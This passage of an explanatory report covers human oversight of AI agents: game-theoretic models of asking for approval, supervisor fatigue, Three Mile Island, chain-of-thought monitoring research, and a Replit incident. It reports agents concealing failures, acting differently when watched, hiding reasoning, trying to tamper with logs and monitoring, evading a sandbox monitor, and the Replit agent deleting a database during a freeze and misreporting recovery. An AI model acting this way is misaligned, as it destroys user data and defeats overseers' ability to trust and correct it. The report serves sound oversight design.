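| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
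|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays** | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
| **Agent asks** | The proposed action goes ahead | The human may keep it, replace it or shut the agent down |

In Overman and Bayati's model, the human cannot override an agent that chooses to act without asking. They left out an override on purpose, to represent fast-moving systems in which people can't intervene by force and safety depends on the agent's willingness to ask.

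In the main version, both players receive the same reward, which falls by a large amount λ if an unsafe action goes ahead and by small amounts when the agent asks and when the human oversees. Both therefore gain by avoiding unsafe actions with as few interruptions as possible. The designer has to specify which actions are unsafe in each situation but doesn't need to know the original agent's goals.

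Overman and Bayati proved that, under two conditions, if the agent benefits from switching from "ask" to "play" in some situation, the switch cannot make the human worse off. The first condition is that the game has a "potential", a single quantity that changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy. The second is that being asked more often does not increase the rest of the human's payoff, meaning the part not included in the potential. If the agent gains by switching to "play", the potential rises by the same amount, and the rest of the human's payoff does not fall.

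When the players share a reward, the result is almost true by definition, because they gain and lose together. A second theorem is more useful to designers. If any pair of strategies avoids all unsafe actions, there is a safe pair that needs the least oversight, and neither player can reduce the oversight by changing strategy alone without giving up safety.

The first guarantee weakens if the human's and agent's interests differ. If each player's reward can depart from the shared one by up to κ per step, a switch that helps the agent may reduce the human's total reward by as much as 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each future step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.99, the value used to train the original agent in one experiment, this is 400κ, so a small conflict of interest at each step can allow a large total loss.

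That experiment used a simulated 10-by-12 grid. Overman and Bayati trained an agent to cross it efficiently, then placed lava on its usual route. The simulated human could recognise lava but did not know the way across, and when it oversaw the agent, it chose a safe move at random. The agent and the human learned separately from the shared reward. Unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero, and the rates of asking and overseeing fell from about 50% to 28%.

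The penalty was 50 points for an unsafe move and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. If later steps are ignored, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of an unsafe move exceeds 0.2/50, or 0.4%, so frequent questions are unsurprising. If the hospital's robots each made one decision a minute and asked the supervisor about 28% of them, the supervisor would receive about 200 questions an hour.

For a more realistic test, Overman and Bayati built 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant follows vague instructions using tools such as email, smart locks and payment services. They trained two copies of a language model, one as the agent and the other as the human, and tested them on 30 scenarios kept out of training. The agent asked in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones. The simulated human oversaw 99.8% of risky situations and 2.7% of safe ones.

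Asking about 3.9% of safe steps could still produce most of the questions in ordinary use. If 10 of every 1,000 steps are risky, the agent would ask about roughly 10 risky steps and 39 safe ones, so about four in five questions would be unnecessary. The scenarios contained a much larger share of risky steps than this example.

The simulated human also had two advantages over a real one. When the agent asked in the tool scenarios, overseeing always led to a safe result, and the penalty for overseeing stayed the same however many questions had come before. The experiment shows that two programs can learn to coordinate. To use such a policy with people, a designer would have to replace the fixed penalty with one that rises as the queue grows, and measure how often a tired person approves a bad action.

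### How supervision can weaken the supervisor

Reducing the number of questions can also leave a supervisor with so few decisions that she is slow to understand a case that needs her. Cummings and Mitchell noted that situation awareness can fall because of boredom as well as overload.

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called a related problem an irony of automation. The more a system can do, the fewer chances its operator has to practise and to follow what is going on, so the operator is least prepared to take over when most needed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this now applies to people who oversee AI agents, which they summarize as "oversight degrades the overseer".

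Part of their evidence is research that links sustained use of AI to lost skills, weaker critical thinking and less ability to spot abnormalities. Beginners may never acquire the knowledge needed to catch a mistake. Experts also rely too heavily on AI, especially just outside their speciality, as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar language.

In other studies of how people oversee agents, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Developers also said they lost familiarity with the code they had to review, which made even simple faults hard to find.

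The evidence is uneven. Mitchell and colleagues cite an initial study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but the study did not measure whether a supervisor would catch a dangerous action. Self-reports show that people find the work tedious, but not how many errors they miss. Developers' shortcuts may also have been a sensible response to lack of time. To separate fatigue and loss of skill from overload, researchers would have to follow the same supervisors for months, keep the number of requests steady, and count the planted errors they still caught.

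Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they do not show that it has happened. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate agents. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour agents that produce confident, simplified plans, which would make careful review even harder.

### Remedies and what they cost

Some proposed remedies make people think before they approve. A supervisor might record her own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or state the assumption her approval depends on. Other remedies save her attention for decisions that need it. Agents can work within agreed limits, software can check whatever doesn't require judgement, and she can review related actions as one batch.

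Organisations can also schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person who oversees an agent should not benefit from approving its output, and that employers should drop productivity targets that discourage careful review.

Many of these measures take time that the supervisor needs for other questions. If a thinking step doubled the hospital supervisor's time per answer from 45 to 90 seconds, the 48 questions she receives each hour would take 72 minutes to answer. The hospital would have to give her fewer robots, hire a second supervisor or have the system ask fewer questions.

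Planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, take less work. If the hospital added one false question for every twenty real ones, the supervisor would answer about 19 more in an eight-hour shift and be busy for 63% of the time instead of 60%. That would be enough to reveal a fall in her detection rate from 90% to 50%, but a fall to 80% could easily be chance. A missed canary can prompt a break or retraining. However, the hospital could also use the records for surveillance of employees, and supervisors might learn to look for the planted errors instead of the real ones.

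Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people have to follow as they happen. This difference is real, but it shows only that adapting will be harder. Mitchell and colleagues accept that better explanations and logs would help, but point out that using them requires the skills that have weakened, and that a better display would not make an exhausting shift less tiring.

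They also reject the view that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. They argue that no one has demonstrated AI that reliable, and that training on people's approval can't produce it if those people have stopped paying attention. The case for automated review is stronger than they suggest, since Anthropic's automatic reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than its paid testers did. But a supervisor who makes only the decisions software can't will see little of the work herself and have to rely on the system's reports for the rest.

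## Whether the supervisor can rely on what the system reports about itself

On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the cooling system of the second reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and a relief valve opened as it should. When the pressure fell, the control system sent a signal to close the valve, but it stuck open. The light in the control room showed only the signal, not the valve's position, so the operators concluded that the valve was shut. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

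Emergency pumps started automatically and could have prevented damage to the reactor core. But the operators, whose process model did not include a leak, worried about filling the system completely and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core lost its covering of water and was severely damaged.

The plant had installed the light after the valve stuck open a year earlier. Its engineers had recognized that operators needed more information about the valve, but the light gave them the wrong information. The operators had other evidence of a leak, because escaping steam heats the pipe behind the valve. Their procedure required them to shut a second valve in the same line if that pipe got hotter than 130°F. But a reading that is always high is easy to ignore, and the pipe had been well above 130°F for weeks without anyone shutting the second valve.

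### Commands and results

The light at Three Mile Island shows in an extreme form what is wrong with a report of a command. A report is evidence of a result only if it is more likely when the result has happened than when it hasn't. For the light, this ratio was

P("closed" | valve closed) / P("closed" | valve stuck open) = 1,

so an operator who looked at it after the signal had gone out should have been no more confident than before. Relief valves at reactors of this make had opened about 150 times, and counts of how often they had stuck open range from three to nine. A light that showed only the command would have been right 94 to 98% of the time without measuring anything, which is enough to earn a crew's trust.

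A better instrument responds to the valve or the steam, whatever the control system has commanded. EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, evaluated acoustic sensors that engineers attach to the outside of a valve or a nearby pipe. Flowing steam is much louder than the background noise around a tightly shut valve.

Suppose a valve sticks open 2% of the time, and a sensor detects 95% of open valves and gives a false alarm for 1% of closed ones. If the sensor stays silent, the chance that the valve is open falls from 2% to about 0.1%. If the alarm sounds, the chance rises to about 66%. Even with a sensor this good, about a third of alarms would be false, so the operators would want a second reading before acting on one.

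After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) called for every licensed plant to have position indicators for relief and safety valves in its control room (*Task IID reactor coolant system relief and safety valves testing requirements*). NRC's *References and Guidance* lists the regulation, which is headed "Direct Indication of Relief and Safety Valve Position".

A direct measurement can also be wrong. In a standard for its own facilities, the US Department of Energy (DOE 1993) advised staff to verify a valve's position by going to look at it, unless radiation or another hazard prevents this. Sensors, cables and displays can all fail, and some failures had gone undetected for a long time.

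Extra instruments also cost money, and they aren't always worth it. The BWR Owners' Group, made up of companies that run boiling water reactors (a different type from the one at Three Mile Island), argued in *Regulatory Relaxation for the Post Accident SRV Position Indication System* (2004) that separate valve indicators had not brought the expected safety benefit. The companies pay for the indicators, so they had an interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible wherever other instruments would reveal an open valve.

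### What 17 developers read and skip

A person supervising an AI agent mostly reads text the agent wrote: a plan before the work, reasoning during it and a summary afterwards. None of this text directly records what happened to the files. An agent could write that the tests passed because it saw them pass, because it assumed they would, or without any basis, and the supervisor couldn't tell which from the sentence alone.

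For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers who used agents for their work, 16 of them several times a week, and found four kinds of oversight.

| Kind of oversight | What developers did | What made it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Control in advance | Set permissions, listed things the agent must never delete, wrote standing instructions | Agents followed instructions only some of the time |
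| Planning together | Drafted a plan with the agent and split the task into small pieces | Developers couldn't tell beforehand how much detail the agent needed |
| Monitoring during the work | Glanced at logs and reasoning, but rarely | An agent that had gone wrong often didn't recover when redirected, so they stopped it and started again |
| Review afterwards | Read the changes, ran tests, asked for diagrams | They hadn't written the code, and each fix meant reviewing it all again |

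The developers put much of their effort into planning, and several then relied on the plan instead of checking the work. One read the plan, objected to anything they disliked, and didn't care what the agent did in between. This assumes that the agent follows its plan, but another developer had found that an agent could make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one.

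Other shortcuts depend to varying degrees on what the agent reports. Tests are the best of them because they run the code. One developer, however, had the agent run the tests and show the results, and so was again relying on the agent's report. A developer can easily avoid this by having separate software run the same tests. Some developers also skimmed the agent's explanations and compared them with its changes, which can reveal a contradiction but not a mistake that appears in both.

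One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted their answers more when they agreed. Agreement is useful only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes. Two agents that read the same outdated document could agree and both be wrong, as the two position calculations on the Royal Majesty were.

The study describes what developers do but doesn't measure how often their shortcuts fail. One developer estimated that an agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time and sounded just as confident when it was wrong. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so the agents were much weaker than today's. The developers also gave their agents small tasks, for which reading the plan and checking the result may be sensible. When a task takes an agent a day, much more happens between the plan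 and the result.

### How well the written reasoning matches

Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents misrepresented the output of their tools, gave reasons that did not reflect what had driven their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. They conclude that having a human in the loop is meaningful only if that person can "independently see into the loop".

Reading an agent's reasoning may reveal a harmful plan before the agent acts on it. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or use a tool. In the July 2025 paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a large group of researchers that included Mikulik (2025) recommended that developers monitor this text alongside their other safety methods. They acknowledged that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed and warned that the ability to monitor models this way might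 be fragile. They asked developers to consider how their design decisions would affect it.

Evidence from 2026 supports the warning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues added in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some were weakening faster than they had anticipated.

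One of these properties is a model's need to write its reasoning down. AISI gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write any working. According to a Chinese news account, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could manage only those estimated to take up to about six. A supervisor who reads this model's reasoning may therefore see nothing of a calculation that an older model would have had to write out.

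AISI also instructed models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The test shows that models can follow such an instruction, but it does not measure how often they omit something important in ordinary use.

Models may also write differently when they expect a reader. In 96% of runs in one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they were told a monitor was watching. Evidence that supervisors gather openly may therefore not reflect how a system behaves at other times.

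In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI team that included Pachocki (2026) studied how well models can reason without writing and control what they write, since either ability could make their written reasoning harder to monitor. Models that predict text better also reason better without writing, and some architecture changes improve this ability too. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase models' control over their written reasoning. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but the team expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

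These findings make innocent-looking reasoning weaker evidence than incriminating reasoning. If an agent writes that it is about to exceed its instructions, a supervisor has good grounds to stop it. If it writes nothing of the kind, that is reassuring only to the extent that the agent would have needed to write it down in order to exceed them, and that need is shrinking. Brodsky (2026) reported in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong.

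Mills (2026) noted in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor. If so, a supervisor would have fewer violations to find but a smaller chance of finding each one.

### Records that the agent cannot change

If an agent's account of its actions may be wrong, a supervisor can instead record those actions by separate means. In AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), monitoring covers a system's actions, its outputs and any other available evidence. Ordinary security software can supply some of that evidence. In one AISI test, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. The attempt did no damage, AISI reported, but it set off a security alert that did not depend on anything the model wrote about itself.

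A record is independent only if the agent cannot alter it. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to tamper with the records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of the company's internal work. The agents' reasoning was still transparent in these cases, and the outside evaluator METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning. The written reasoning gave useful evidence of an attack on the other records, so both are worth keeping. The attempts also show why a log should be kept on a system the agent cannot write to, as with the recorder behind the approval screen that traces where each file came from.

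A record of actions is useful only if someone can interpret it. AISI tested this with simulated sandboxes and a monitor that saw the model's actions but not its reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complex actions.

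The 45% figure comes from a pre-release version of the model, which AISI tested with its safeguards switched off. It also excludes the runs in which the model refused, which made up 64% of the total. If the model refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 0.36 × 0.45, or 16%, of all runs there. Even 16% is far too high for a monitor to be the only safeguard. AISI concluded that monitoring remains useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

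A supervisor can choose the source of each report according to what she wants to know.

| Question | What the agent can supply | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| What will it do next? | Its plan | Its permissions, which show what it could do |
| What did it do? | A summary | A log on a system the agent cannot write to |
| Did the action work? | A statement that it did | The file, database or valve itself |
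| Why did it do it? | Its written reasoning | Repeated runs with one condition changed |
| Does a limit still hold? | A repetition of the limit | A harmless attempt to break it, which should fail |

The agent's own account is most valuable for plans and reasons, because a log shows nothing until the agent acts, and least valuable for results, which somebody can usually measure. A designer who can fund only one independent source of information should therefore use it to check the effects of irreversible actions.

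Each kind of evidence has drawbacks. A supervisor reading at 250 words a minute would need two hours to read 30,000 words of reasoning, so in practice another model reads it and the supervisor relies on that model's report. Keeping the reasoning informative may also mean giving up designs that would make a model more capable. Independent records need storage, maintenance and people who understand them, and they may contain private data.

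Adding safeguards to a running operation can interrupt it. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after agents in one test took sustained action against real people. It tightened internet access, redesigned tests and added real-time monitoring. AISI reported the incident in August 2026 and could not resume most of its testing until around the end of September, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

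It is easiest to add a recorder before anyone needs it. At Three Mile Island, the reactor's manufacturer had installed a temporary data recorder for the start-up and never removed it. The recorder preserved much of the information investigators later used, although no rule required a plant to have one.

### A code freeze at Replit

The same doubts apply to messages the supervisor sends. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit when the agent deleted his live database. Lemkin wrote on X that he had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was not to change anything. According to his posts, the agent had also covered up faults with invented data, and after the deletion it reported that the database could not be restored. Lemkin tried anyway and succeeded in restoring it.

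Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on X and called it "unacceptable". He announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and was working on a mode in which the agent could only plan and chat. Dhanorkar and colleagues list the deletion among irreversible errors, but by Lemkin's account it was reversible and the agent's report was wrong. A supervisor who believed the report might not have tried to recover the data, which could have made the loss permanent.

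The agent also wrote, in messages that Lemkin posted, that it had panicked. Somebody could check the deletion and the restored data in the database, but the explanation is only more text from the system under investigation, so it is poor evidence of the cause. Replit's remedies didn't depend on the explanation. They address the agent's ability to write to the live database during the freeze.

Lemkin's freeze was stated only in words, so the agent could read and repeat it but still break it. A limit set in the database's permissions would not have depended on the agent's compliance. Supervisors need both kinds of limit because permissions can't express every instruction, but they should know which limits depend only on the agent's compliance.

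### Confirming that a limit or stop still holds

A supervisor who sets a limit needs to know that the system received it, that it interpreted it as she meant it, that something enforces it, and that it is still in force an hour later. An acknowledgement confirms only receipt, and each of the other conditions can fail separately. For example, a hospital robot may receive the current list of closed wards, then restart after a fault and load last week's list.

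The robot could include the number of its current list in every status message. The supervisor's computer would compare that number with its own and raise an alarm if they differed. The number is still the robot's own report, so the hospital could also fit sensors to the doors of closed wards. These would detect a robot passing through even if it had the right list but was mistaken about where it was.

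Where a breach would be serious, the supervisor's software can test whether a limit on the agent is enforced. During a freeze on database changes, for example, it might use the agent's credentials to try to write one harmless row to the live database, once at the start and again at intervals. If the database accepts the row, the freeze is only an instruction to the agent, and the database does not enforce it. The test must use the same access as the agent, because the database might reject a write from another account and still accept one from the agent.

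Another method is to make permission expire. Suppose the supervisor's computer renews each robot's permission to move every 3 seconds, and the permission lasts 10 seconds from the last renewal. If the wireless link fails, a robot travelling at 1 metre per second covers at most 10 metres before it begins to stop. The supervisor can know that the permission has run out without a message from the robot, but she has to trust the mechanism that enforces the expiry, which should therefore be separate from the software that plans the route.

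A shorter permission stops the robot sooner but causes more false stops. If the network loses 2% of renewals at random, a 10-second permission lapses only when three in a row are lost. With twelve robots, that would happen about once every nine hours. A 4-second permission lapses after a single loss, which would cause nearly 300 false stops an hour. Real losses cluster near lifts and thick walls, so the hospital would have to measure its own network before choosing a duration.

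Expiry stops an AI agent less completely, because a program the agent started may keep running after the agent's credentials run out. The coding harness that reported a command as aborted while it ran to the end had the same fault as the light at Three Mile Island. Both showed that an order had been given, not whether it had been carried out. The operating system can show whether the program has ended, and the service the program was using can show whether requests are still arriving. Until one of them confirms the stop, the supervisor should assume it may have failed and use another means, such as cutting the agent's network connection.
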